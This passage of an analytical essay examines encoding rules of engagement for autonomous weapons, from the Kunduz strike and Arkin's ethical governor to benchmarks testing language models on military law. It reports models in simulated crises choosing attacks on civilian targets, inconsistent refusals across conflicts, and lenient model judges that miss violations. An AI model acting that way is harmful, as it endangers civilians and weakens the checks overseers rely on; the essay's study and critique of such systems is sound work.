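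Shortly after midnight an American B-1 bomber found the tankers. In its video, Klein saw the two trucks, some smaller vehicles and a crowd that his air controller estimated at about 70 people. An informant said they were all insurgents. Klein questioned the informant only through an intelligence officer and an interpreter, and repeatedly had the officer check that there were no civilians.

The Deutscher Bundestag's *Stenografisches Protokoll der 6. Sitzung des Verteidigungsausschusses* (2010) records Klein's explanation of his thinking to a parliamentary inquiry. An ambush had wounded three of his soldiers that day, and two of his companies were hours away. He had warnings of vehicle bombs, and a tanker bomb had killed 39 people in Kandahar nine days earlier. He thought the insurgents might free the trucks at any moment and use them against his base or a police post. He also expected ordinary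 villagers to be at home, because it was the middle of the night during Ramadan.

At 12.48 the bomber left to refuel. When the air controller asked for a replacement, headquarters told him it could send one only if Klein declared "troops in contact", meaning that coalition troops were in contact with the enemy. Klein had no troops at the river, but at about 1 a.m. he made the declaration, and two American F-15s arrived within minutes.

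Klein told the inquiry that the rules expressly allowed the declaration for an imminent threat. He said he had interpreted them realistically, though others might say broadly. He said he had wanted the aircraft mainly to see what was happening, and had never claimed that his troops were at the scene. The pilots suggested flying low over the sandbank to scatter the people there. Klein refused, reasoning that the people had been hearing aircraft for two hours and had not taken them seriously. He chose two 500-pound bombs over heavier ones, and they fell at 1.49.

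Among the dead were Abdul Hanan's sons, aged 12 and 8. Nobody has established the total, and the counts differ widely:

| Who counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Klein's headquarters, that night | 56 killed |
| Afghan government commission | 99 killed, of whom 30 were civilians |
| UN mission in Afghanistan | 74 civilians killed |
| German federal prosecutor | About 50 killed or injured, mostly Taliban |
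| Reports collected by the German parliament | Between 14 and 142 killed |

Klein estimated his figure from the video as 80 per cent of the 70 people he thought were there. Germany later paid 5,000 dollars each to the families of 91 dead and to 11 injured people, without admitting liability.

### Met in words, missed in substance

The parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2011 that Klein had made procedural mistakes and broken some of the NATO-led force's rules of engagement. It found that he should not have ordered the strike, but that his decision was understandable because he had been trying to protect his soldiers.

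The Left Party, which opposed the war, was harsher. In *Die Katastrophe von Kundus*, the party's account of the inquiry, Buchholz, Höger and colleagues (2011) say Klein broke the rules by acting without a superior's approval, consulting no legal adviser, skipping the targeting procedure, falsely declaring contact with the enemy, refusing a low warning pass and failing to have the site examined promptly afterwards. Klein testified that he had consulted no superior, had let the officer who doubled as legal adviser sleep, and had turned down the low pass, but he disputed what the rules required of him.

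Klein used the declaration to get aircraft for an attack on two trucks stuck in a river. If he was right that an imminent threat was enough, the declaration may have satisfied the wording of the condition. But the condition was presumably meant to reserve aircraft for troops who urgently needed them, and General McChrystal's directive had restricted air strikes near civilians only two months earlier.

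A program that checked only whether someone had declared "troops in contact" would have sent the F-15s. A better one could have compared the tankers' position with those of coalition troops, found no troops nearby and prompted Klein to explain. It would still have needed a way to decide whether a stuck tanker five kilometres away was an imminent threat. A simpler improvement would be to require separate approval for bombing, so that a commander could not use the same declaration to get aircraft to watch the enemy and then to attack.

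### What the courts decided

Germany's federal prosecutor closed the criminal case in April 2010, accepting Klein's claim that he had expected to hit only insurgents and considering the strike lawful. The prosecutor treated any breach of the rules of engagement as irrelevant, because the coalition had imposed those rules on itself for political reasons and they protected civilians more than the law did. The prosecutor added that even if Klein should have foreseen several dozen civilian deaths, they would not have been disproportionate to the military advantage. The parliamentary inquiry, which had much of the same evidence, found that the strike could not be considered proportionate.

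Hanan failed to have the case reopened. A court in Düsseldorf rejected his request in 2011 because his submission did not deal properly with the evidence, and the Federal Constitutional Court found in 2015 that the investigation had been adequate. In a separate compensation case, the Federal Court of Justice held in 2016 that German state liability law did not cover foreigners whom German forces harmed in a war abroad. It also found that Klein had not breached his duty, because he could not have foreseen that civilians were there.

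In February 2021, 17 judges of the European court decided unanimously that Germany had investigated the deaths properly. They did not rule on whether the strike itself was legal (Verfassungsblog, 2021). Klein had by then become a brigadier general, according to ECCHR, a human rights group that supported Hanan's case.

### What disagreement proves

Differences between allies' rules on the same battlefield are weak evidence against a single correct moral code for combat, because many of them had little to do with morality. Governments had different laws, different parties to satisfy and different fears about casualties. Germany, for example, was willing to fight the Taliban in the north but not in the south, though it did not think fighting them in the south was wrong.

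Some of the disagreement was probably moral. Saideman (2009) wrote in a policy brief that caveats reflected "profound differences among NATO countries on the use of force". His later work with Auerswald is consistent with this. It explains how a reluctant party turns its objections into caveats, but the party might object because it fears losing votes or because it thinks the killing is wrong. Both motives were plausible in Germany, where the memory of the Second World War made many people wary of any fighting.

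A purely moral disagreement would show that codifying combat ethics requires someone to choose between answers that decent governments dispute, but even that would not show that every side was equally right. Caveats let NATO avoid choosing, because each country could apply its own answer to its own soldiers.

### One machine, two sets of rules

Two allies who shared an armed drone could not avoid the choice so easily. They might program it to follow the stricter rule on each point, so that it does only what both allow. If one ally forbids fire within 300 metres of a hospital and the other within 500, the drone holds fire within 500. If one allows attacks on suspected lookouts and the other forbids them, it does not attack them.

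If a drone may fly only the missions that every partner allows, each new partner can reduce the number of missions available. Suppose ten countries each forbid a tenth of the possible missions, chosen independently at random. All ten would allow only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of the missions. The drone would avoid political complaints but would be unavailable for much of the war.

A more serious problem arises when one partner requires what another forbids. Sometimes a third option satisfies both. American rules oblige a commander to defend his unit, while most European troops could not shoot a suspected lookout, but a mixed patrol could follow both sets of rules by taking cover. Suppose, however, that one partner lets a coalition drone fire only to defend coalition troops, while another has adopted a rule like General Dallaire's in Rwanda, which requires using all available means to stop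 the murder of civilians. The drone finds militiamen shooting villagers at a roadblock, with no coalition soldiers in the area and no time to use anything but a missile. The coalition cannot follow both rules, because the first forbids firing the missile and the second requires it.

"The stricter rule" has no meaning when one coalition partner is stricter about using force and the other is stricter about protecting people. A programmer could make a drone hold its fire whenever the rules conflict, but that would give priority to the rule limiting force. The governments would have to agree beforehand which duty came first.

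Alternatively, the drone could switch to the rules of whichever country was operating it. This would preserve each country's caveats but encourage commanders to hand the controls to the ally with the most permissive rules, much as Hillier turned to more flexible contingents. The partners could forbid a change of operator once the drone had found a target, but they would still have to define "operator". At Kunduz, a German colonel chose the target, American pilots dropped the bombs and a NATO headquarters supplied the aircraft.

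Coalition partners could also combine the two methods by using the operator's rules for most decisions but letting either partner insist on a warning. At Kunduz, the pilots could then have flown low over the sandbank despite Klein's refusal. He thought the people there would ignore a low pass, but villagers who had come for fuel might well have run.

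## Rules of engagement as program constraints

Two allies that shared a drone would have to write their rules as *executable constraints*, which a program can check before it allows an action. The roboticist Ronald Arkin worked out in detail how to do this. By 2009, he and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology had built a prototype with US Army funding and run it in a simulator.

### Arkin's ethical governor

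An ethical governor is a program that sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out, and it can block the attack. It is named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast.

Each rule in the governor is a record whose fields state whether the rule forbids or requires an attack, whether it comes from the law or from the rules of engagement, and whether it is switched on for the current mission. The record also contains an explanation of the rule in ordinary words for the operator and a logical formula for when the rule applies. For the rule protecting cultural property, the formula is true if the program has identified a target and the target is near a cultural landmark. Unlike the legal rules, the rules of engagement change from one mission to the next, depending on the orders.

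For an attack to go ahead, every active prohibition must be false and at least one active obligation must be true. If nothing forbids the attack but nothing requires it either, the governor blocks it. This is one way to handle permissions, which are incomplete instructions for a machine. Arkin's drone would not attack the enemy's cooks and clerks unless someone had written an obligation that covered them. But someone still has to write the obligations, and one in the simulation was "Enemy convoys must be engaged".

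The program then estimates the damage. It starts with the most effective weapon and searches for the release point that would do the least harm without breaking a prohibition. If the harm is still too great for the importance of the target, it tries a less effective weapon. A table sets the limit according to the target's military importance, which is rated from 1 to 5. An attack on a target at level 2 may cause "low" collateral damage, at level 3 or 4 "medium", and at level 5 "high".

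This table codifies proportionality because the program can produce a verdict without anyone weighing the particular case. The limits that Israeli intelligence officers described in Gaza codified it in much the same way. The prototype's values were hypothetical, but whoever entered real ones would be making a single moral judgment about all later attacks.

In the best-known demonstration, a simulated drone detected enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery, inside the zone where it was allowed to attack. The researchers had set its control software to attack every enemy it identified, so it proposed an attack. The governor blocked the attack because its records listed the cemetery as a cultural landmark. In another run, an enemy convoy was between a hospital, a crowded apartment block and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings, although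 the people in the taxi might have died.

The simulations show that a program can apply stored rules to stored facts, but they provide little evidence that the rules were right. The prohibition on attacking cultural property covered religious buildings and historic monuments, among other things. A cemetery is not obviously either, so a person had decided beforehand whether the prohibition applied to it. The rule on hospitals allowed attacks on them "in no circumstances" and made no exception for a hospital that the enemy was misusing. Arkin and his colleagues also assumed that machines would eventually be able to tell fighters from civilians accurately, which the simulations did not test.

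### Rules with exceptions

More recent software from civilian robotics has a standard form for exceptions. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, describe a program that checks a care robot's conduct against its rules while the robot is working. They use "SLEEC" rules, which stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Each rule has a trigger, a response and a list of exceptions with their own responses. One of them covers a robot that helps diabetic patients exercise:

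- If the patient is not exercising, show the next exercise after one minute,
- unless he did too few repetitions, in which case encourage him,
- unless the robot has already encouraged him, in which case ask him on a screen how to continue,
- unless the exercise has caused a physical problem, in which case suspend the session and call a nurse.

This form would suit rules of engagement, which often consist of a flat prohibition followed by exceptions. The program also seems fast enough. In 750 simulated situations, it chose the expected response every time, nearly always in less than a tenth of a second. However, the researchers supplied the facts directly, not through the robot's sensors, and derived the expected responses from the rules, so the result shows that the program follows its rules as written. They demonstrated only the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, and that prototype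 could not yet handle time limits such as the one-minute wait.

Following a rule as written can be dangerous. The program considers an exception only if all the exceptions above it also apply. If a patient finishes his repetitions but hurts himself, it never reaches the line about the nurse, and the robot shows him the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues put that line last on purpose, so that the robot would try encouragement first, and they leave severe problems to the robot's other software. But someone might use the same pattern for a weapon:

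- If the target is an identified enemy soldier, attack,
- unless he is near a protected site, in which case ask headquarters,
- unless he is surrendering, in which case hold fire.

Most people would read this as protecting anyone who surrenders. If it were encoded the same way as the exercise rule, the weapon would shoot a man surrendering in an open field, because with no protected site nearby the program would never check whether he was surrendering. Software that looks for contradictions between rules might miss this mistake, since the rule doesn't contradict itself. Arkin's design avoids the mistake by checking every prohibition separately.

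### Orders as signed instruments

A weapon also needs a way to establish whose rules it should apply and who may change them. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose that armed forces register each autonomous system and attach its rules of engagement, targeting directives and commander's intent to it as digitally signed documents. A "legal interlock", built into the hardware of a physical system, would check each action against these documents in advance, then allow it, refuse it or refer it to a named commander. For some kinds of attack, several officers' interlocks would all have to approve the action.

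Before launch, the commander would set limits on the area, the duration and the types of target. If the system lost contact with headquarters, its authority would end when it reached those limits. Allies could record their national caveats in a shared document that both countries' interlocks applied. An investigator could later find out who authorised an attack, under which version of the orders and on what data.

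The proposal is least convincing about commander's intent. Blycha and colleagues describe a scheme in which a planner pairs each paragraph of the mission plan with a fixed rule that states a condition and what it permits or forbids. But commanders explain their intent so that subordinates can act sensibly when the orders don't fit the situation, and a fixed rule would cover only the situations its drafter had foreseen.

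The military part is also still a proposal. Its main example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, and the paper leaves lethal autonomous weapons for later work.

### One rule in logic

Suppose a weapon may fire only if the target belongs to a force declared hostile (*H*), the program has identified it (*I*), it is not on the no-strike list (*N*), it is not in a no-fire area (*A*), and the expected civilian casualties (*C*) are below the threshold (*T*). In logical notation, where → means "only if", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not", the rule is:

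*fire* → *H* ∧ *I* ∧ ¬*N* ∧ ¬*A* ∧ (*C* < *T*)

The program must not fire if any condition is false. Even when all of them are true, it needs something else to start an attack, such as Arkin's obligations. A designer who changed "only if" to "if" would be wrongly assuming that the five conditions cover everything that matters, even though a surrendering soldier may meet all five.

The program would get its answers in different ways:

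| Condition | Source of the answer |
|---|---|
| Declared hostile | Looked up in the current orders |
| Identified | Sensed |
| Off the no-strike list | Looked up, using the target's position |
| Outside no-fire areas | Looked up, using the target's position |
| Below the casualty threshold | Evaluated, from an estimate of who is nearby and what the weapon would do to them |

The look-ups are the easiest to program, but they can go wrong if data are missing. A program that searches an empty no-strike list, as one aboard the gunship at Kunduz might have done, finds no match and treats the target as unprotected. The designer should therefore make the program block firing if the list is missing or out of date. Looking up a declaration needs similar care, because a program that checked only whether the Mahdi Army was on the Baghdad list would have missed the suspension of its hostile status.

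A program can easily compare the casualty estimate with the threshold. Producing the estimate is harder, because someone or something has to work out how many people are in a house, which the drone team in Kabul got wrong.

### An exact rule and an inexact sensor

Identification causes the most trouble, even if the rule about it is perfectly clear. Suppose 1,000 people live in a district and 20 of them are fighters. A sensor classifies people correctly 95 per cent of the time, whether they are fighters or civilians. It flags 19 of the 20 fighters. It also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 980 civilians, which is 49 people. The proportion of flagged people who really are fighters is

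19 / (19 + 49) ≈ 28 per cent.

A program that followed the rule "attack only people identified as fighters" without logical error would attack 49 civilians and 19 fighters.

The Iraq card required a soldier to have "reasonable certainty" that the particular target was legitimate. A sensor that is 95 per cent accurate does not provide that certainty, because a person it flags has only a 28 per cent chance of being a legitimate target. To raise that chance to 95 per cent while still finding 19 fighters, the sensor could misidentify only one of the 980 civilians.

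If a second sensor were just as accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, it would confirm about 18 of the 19 fighters and only two or three of the 49 civilians. But the mistakes are likely to coincide, because a shovel that looks like a rifle to one camera will probably look like a rifle to another. Watching for longer doesn't always help either, as the Kabul strike showed.

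The result also depends on where the weapon is used. If 900 of the 1,000 people were fighters, as they might be along a line of trenches, the same sensor would flag 855 fighters and five civilians, so more than 99 per cent of the people it flagged would be fighters. Choosing where to send the weapon can therefore protect more civilians than improving its rules.

The same arithmetic applies to soldiers, who also misidentify people. But a soldier in a market usually knows that most of the people around him are not fighters, and can demand stronger evidence before he shoots. A designer would have to give the program an estimate of how common fighters are in each place, and update it when the fighters move.

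### What constrained autonomous drones in Ukraine

In June 2026 the head of a Ukrainian drone company told New Scientist that fully autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a test two years earlier. The drones were "set to destroy anything in a given area", according to the summary in Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a contested town in the east, and treats the report as unconfirmed.

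The Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) gives more details from the company's head, Alexander Kokhanovskyy. The quadcopters flew to the front line, then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which their software was supposed to find and attack any target in the set area. People later sent piloted drones to inspect the results, found a couple of dead soldiers, and concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. The operators had no video or other link to the drones after launch. Kokhanovskyy said that "everything it sees will be killed", as quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. He said his company had not repeated the test.

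By his account, the only constraint was the area. The drones did not check whether a target was a medic, was badly wounded or had his hands up. A programmer who misunderstood the term "free-fire area" would build a similar system. A well-chosen part of the front might contain no civilians, but it could still contain soldiers whom the law protects. The test is weak evidence of what Ukraine normally does. InternetUA also reports that a Ukrainian commander said his pilots used only semi-autonomous systems, with people making the key decisions.

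A Russian drone that killed three Ukrainians in July 2026 had a different constraint. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that it ran on an Nvidia minicomputer, which the company does not sell in Russia but buyers can get through resale markets. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, an opinion piece by Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), discusses the legal question of who intended the deaths and describes how they happened. The operators had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station and had no link to it in flight. It failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians.

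A limit on how close the drone could fly to occupied buildings might have prevented those deaths, if its sensors and steering had been good enough to maintain that distance. A better rule about targets would not have prevented them, because the drone apparently hit the building before it reached the tanks. A casualty estimate might not have helped either, since the American method assumes that the weapon will work as planned. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that once jamming cuts the link to a drone, only what the operators entered before launch remains relevant to their liability.

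Other weapons have tighter limits than their technology requires. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the American Altius drone, which can find and track targets by itself. The chief executive of its manufacturer said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. That limit is partly procedural, so an army could relax it more easily than it could improve a sensor.

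### What American policy requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to Just Security, people who authorise or operate these weapons must follow the law of war, safety regulations and military doctrine. They must also obey their rules of engagement, which are orders.

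These duties fall on people, so a commander could follow his rules of engagement with a weapon that had none of them in its software, provided he used it only where they allowed everything it might do. The word "appropriate" also makes the requirement a standard. American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances.

The directive's definitions raise a similar difficulty. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. A Just Security article gives the example of a swarm of drones sent to attack a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but that has scattered by the time the drones arrive. A program might recognise each tank, but it could not determine from an image whether a lone tank still belonged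 to the group the commander had selected, or whether he would want the drones to search for it.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the aim is to ensure that autonomous weapons respect "the chain of command and operational authorities". The deadline passed in early September, but in November Blycha and colleagues found no public evidence of an update, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. If the new text requires weapons to check who has authority to approve a strike, designers will have to encode part of the approval chain. A program could check whether the right commander had approved a strike, but not whether the commander had good reason to approve it.

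## Language models that read the rules as text

Arkin's governor needs a true or false answer for every term in its rules, so someone has to define "hostile intent" before the program can use it. A language model, a program that learns from text and produces text in reply, can work without that definition because its training text contains many examples of people describing behaviour as hostile, suspicious or harmless. If an operator gives it a rule of engagement and a description of a man with a phone on a hillside, it can output a verdict, much as a soldier can apply the word "reasonable" without a definition. A designer could therefore give a machine the same card that soldiers receive, and experiments can test how well the machine applies it.

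### A model at a checkpoint

*A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which drones, ground vehicles and robots guarded a checkpoint with four gates. The researchers wrote ten rules of engagement, ten rules on procedure and ten on what each machine could do. An operator gave a command in ordinary English, and a small language model turned it into instructions for the machines.

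The model received only three of the 30 rules, which a search program picked for their similarity to the command. The program measured similarity partly by dividing the number of words the command and a rule shared by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "An unknown vehicle is approaching the west gate" shares two of 17 words with the procedure for unknown vehicles, but only one of 22, the word "is", with the main rule on lethal force. In the researchers' example of such a vehicle, the search picked neither the rule on lethal force nor the one on ambiguous intent, so the model planned without them. Giving the model every rule would solve this, since all 30 fit on a page or two.

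The rules also leave a lot to interpret. The first forbids lethal or violent force "unless hostile intent is confirmed by sensor evidence". A camera can confirm that a man is holding a phone, but someone or something still has to decide whether he is using it with hostile intent and how much evidence counts as confirmation. The tenth reads, "If intent is ambiguous, default to defensive monitoring." This default is cautious, but it helps only if the model recognises the ambiguity.

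A second model, the judge, checked each plan against the rules before the machines carried it out, and checked the result afterwards. The researchers gave the same ten commands to four models and scored them by the judge's verdict and by a stricter test that required every action and rule to be right. Gemma-2B, the smallest model, scored 100 per cent on both. Llama-3.1-8B scored 80 per cent by the judge's verdict and 70 per cent on the stricter test. Qwen-2.5-7B did worst, failing every command in three of the five categories.

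The commands mostly tested whether a model kept at least one machine at every gate. None required it to decide whether anyone had hostile intent, so even a perfect score is no evidence that it can do so.

The judge was also a weak check. It was the same model as the planner with different instructions, so it probably made many of the same mistakes. It could also be too lenient. When the operator ordered every machine to the east gate, some models obeyed and left other gates unguarded. The strict test counted this as a failure, but the judge could pass it if the checkpoint as a whole seemed well watched. A few lines of code that counted the machines at each gate would have caught the violation every time.

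Speed is another difficulty. Gemma-2B took an average of 4.2 seconds to get from command to completed action on a desktop computer without a graphics processor. A car at 60 km/h covers about 70 metres in that time.

### Exams and battle plans

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models directly on the law with 519 multiple-choice questions. The questions came from the Pentagon's law of war manual, a Marine Corps text on rules of engagement and the military's ethics regulation. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 scored highest, at about 95 per cent, and Mistral 7B scored lowest, at 81 per cent.

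One question describes an attack that will probably cause 15 civilian casualties and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer allows the attack only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. A model can get this right by recognising the wording of the rule, without deciding whether 15 casualties would be excessive. Jenks made a similar complaint about the Army's training for soldiers. The models did less well when they had to weigh competing values or apply proportionality under uncertainty. Johns and colleagues warn that high scores do not show readiness for autonomous use.

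*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task. It took 136 situations from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and had nine models write a plan for each. Three models then marked the plans against checklists that three experts in military law had written. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law at 92 per cent of the points where a violation was possible. Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, complied at 31 per cent. All three markers were among the nine models tested, so they partly marked their own work.

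Most violations happened because a model overlooked a legal constraint, not because it mentioned one and then ignored it. Having models write out their reasoning first raised compliance by about four percentage points on average.

Missing information caused more trouble. When the researchers removed 60 per cent of the sentences describing a situation, Claude's decision-quality score fell from 0.84 to 0.52. The models relied on whatever simple facts remained, such as the number of troops on each side, and did not generally become more cautious or ask for more information. When reports contradicted each other, the models tended to follow one and ignore the rest. A rule like the checkpoint's default for ambiguous intent would do little good in a model that rarely treats a situation as ambiguous.

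### Models compared with lawyers

Li and colleagues also compared five models with experts in military law on whether plans broke the law, using 27 of the scenarios. When the models used the experts' checklists, they agreed with the experts 88.9 per cent of the time on average. When they used their own legal judgment, agreement fell to 71.1 per cent, and the share of lawful plans they wrongly judged unlawful rose from about 6 per cent to 20 per cent. Roughly half the plans were lawful, so guessing would have produced about 50 per cent agreement.

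The models did much better when lawyers had first turned principles such as proportionality into specific things to check. When the models had to apply the terms without that help, their answers differed from the lawyers' in more than a quarter of cases. This counts against the idea that language models will make written codes unnecessary. But the test covered only 27 cases, and the models date from early 2026, so stronger ones may already have narrowed the gap.

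Models have come closer to experts' judgments on some civilian rules. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) compared models' and lawyers' ratings of how well 120 excerpts complied with the European Union's AI Act. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating was within one point of the lawyers' median on all but seven excerpts, although some other models tended to give higher ratings than the lawyers did.

### The same case with different answers

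A soldier who applies a rule properly should reach the same verdict however the facts are worded. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar in language models, using hypothetical violations of international law in which the attacker and the victim were swapped. For example, Russia attacks Ukraine in one version and Ukraine attacks Russia in the other. Seven models classified the act, rated its severity and argued each side's case. Another model scored the difference between the two answers from 0 to 15.

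Across 5,600 pairs, all seven models treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than fictional or uncontested ones. In 22 per cent of the contested pairs, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise of the story for only one of the two countries. Rewording the opening sentence also changed the answers a good deal, so some of the differences had nothing to do with countries. Swapping contested countries added 1.24 points to the difference that rewording produced. Both kinds of inconsistency matter at a checkpoint, where two operators may describe the same car differently.

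The three commercial models in WARBENCH refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar.

Results also vary when the starting point is the same. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises, 30 for each of three models. Six copies of a model played six countries for 14 turns, choosing from a menu of actions that included bombing hospitals and refugee camps. Every crisis began identically except for the region. At least one country attacked a civilian target in five of Gemini-2.5's 30 runs and in 20 of LLaMA-3.1's. A tester who watched Gemini only once would probably have seen no such attack. The models were playing governments, not soldiers with a rules-of-engagement card, so these rates don't show how they would follow such rules.

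### What testing can establish

Armies are already buying systems of this kind. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents search intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines how much such testing can establish, based on a review of 240 published testing practices, mostly American, British and NATO, rather than new tests.

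A test helps predict what a system will do in the field only if the system behaves the same way in both. An AI agent works through a task in many steps, and each step depends on the one before, so a small early difference can lead two runs to different results. An agent with a memory also changes as it works, even if nobody updates the software. In one scenario, a naval officer coming on watch inherits a picture of the surrounding ships that mixes the system's inferences with actual observations, and the officer cannot tell them apart.

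Richard and colleagues conclude that published methods cannot support a broad claim that such a system will behave properly. They think narrower claims are possible if the methods mature. A tester might show that the system is fit for one limited role, that its intermediate steps and its final answer were both acceptable, or that its results vary only within a known range. A separate program could also block certain actions before they take effect.

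Measuring the variation takes many runs. If a system broke a rule once in every 100 runs on average, it would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing 300 independent test runs without a violation. After 300 clean runs, a tester could be fairly confident that the rate was below one in 100. At a checkpoint with 1,000 cars a day, that could still mean nearly ten violations daily. The calculation assumes that the test cars resemble the real ones and that the system has not changed since the tests.

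A program that checks each action gives firmer assurance for some rules. A no-strike check, for example, works however the model arrived at its order. But such a program cannot check whether the model was right to attribute hostile intent to a driver, because the language model is there to make judgments that ordinary code cannot. For those judgments, a tester can at most estimate the probability of error, and only if people agree on the right answers.

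Using another model to supply the answers does not solve this. Richard and colleagues cite research in which model judges changed their verdicts when someone reworded the marking instructions without changing their meaning. They recommend such judges for exploring and sorting results, not for certifying a system. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports a similar warning from human examiners after models attempted a Polish legal qualifying exam. One examiner said a model's written judgment "looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

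Armies accept that soldiers vary too, so variation alone is not a good reason to reject a model. But soldiers differ from one another, while a hundred drones running the same model may all make the same mistake.

### Agreement and judgment

If a later model agreed with military lawyers in 99 cases out of 100, that would weaken the premise that a machine needs a written moral code, but it would not affect the anti-codifiability thesis.

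Agreement would still not prove that the model could judge new cases, because it might have seen similar ones in training. Li and colleagues discarded scenarios that models seemed to have memorised, but their more rigorous check worked only on models whose internal probabilities they could inspect, which excluded the commercial ones. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) concludes that memorisation alone does not easily explain how language models apply rules, and that they seem to have some grasp of the concepts. If that holds for military rules, a model might handle a situation the drafters had not foreseen.

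Judgment also includes noticing when a rule should give way. *Blind Refusal* (2026) measured how often models discussed whether a rule should give way when a user wanted help evading it. Where an exception was justified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 discussed it in 82 per cent of its replies, and Nemotron-3 Nano in 37 per cent. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had already decided. The model followed precedent even when the defendant was portrayed sympathetically, while sympathy influenced the judges. Posner and Saran count the judges' willingness to depart from rules as a strength. An army might prefer the model's consistency at a checkpoint, but the judges' willingness to make exceptions would better protect someone like the half-dressed runner Orwell did not shoot.

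It also matters whose answers a model's verdicts match, since American and European soldiers disagreed about whether they could shoot a suspected lookout. A useful test would give a model the same new cases under each country's rules and check whether its verdicts changed with the rules. It would then alter one detail at a time. For example, the verdict on a man with a shovel should change if the model is told that local farmers dig at night, but not if it is told his name. None of these studies ran that test with the rules of a real operation, and most such rules are secret.
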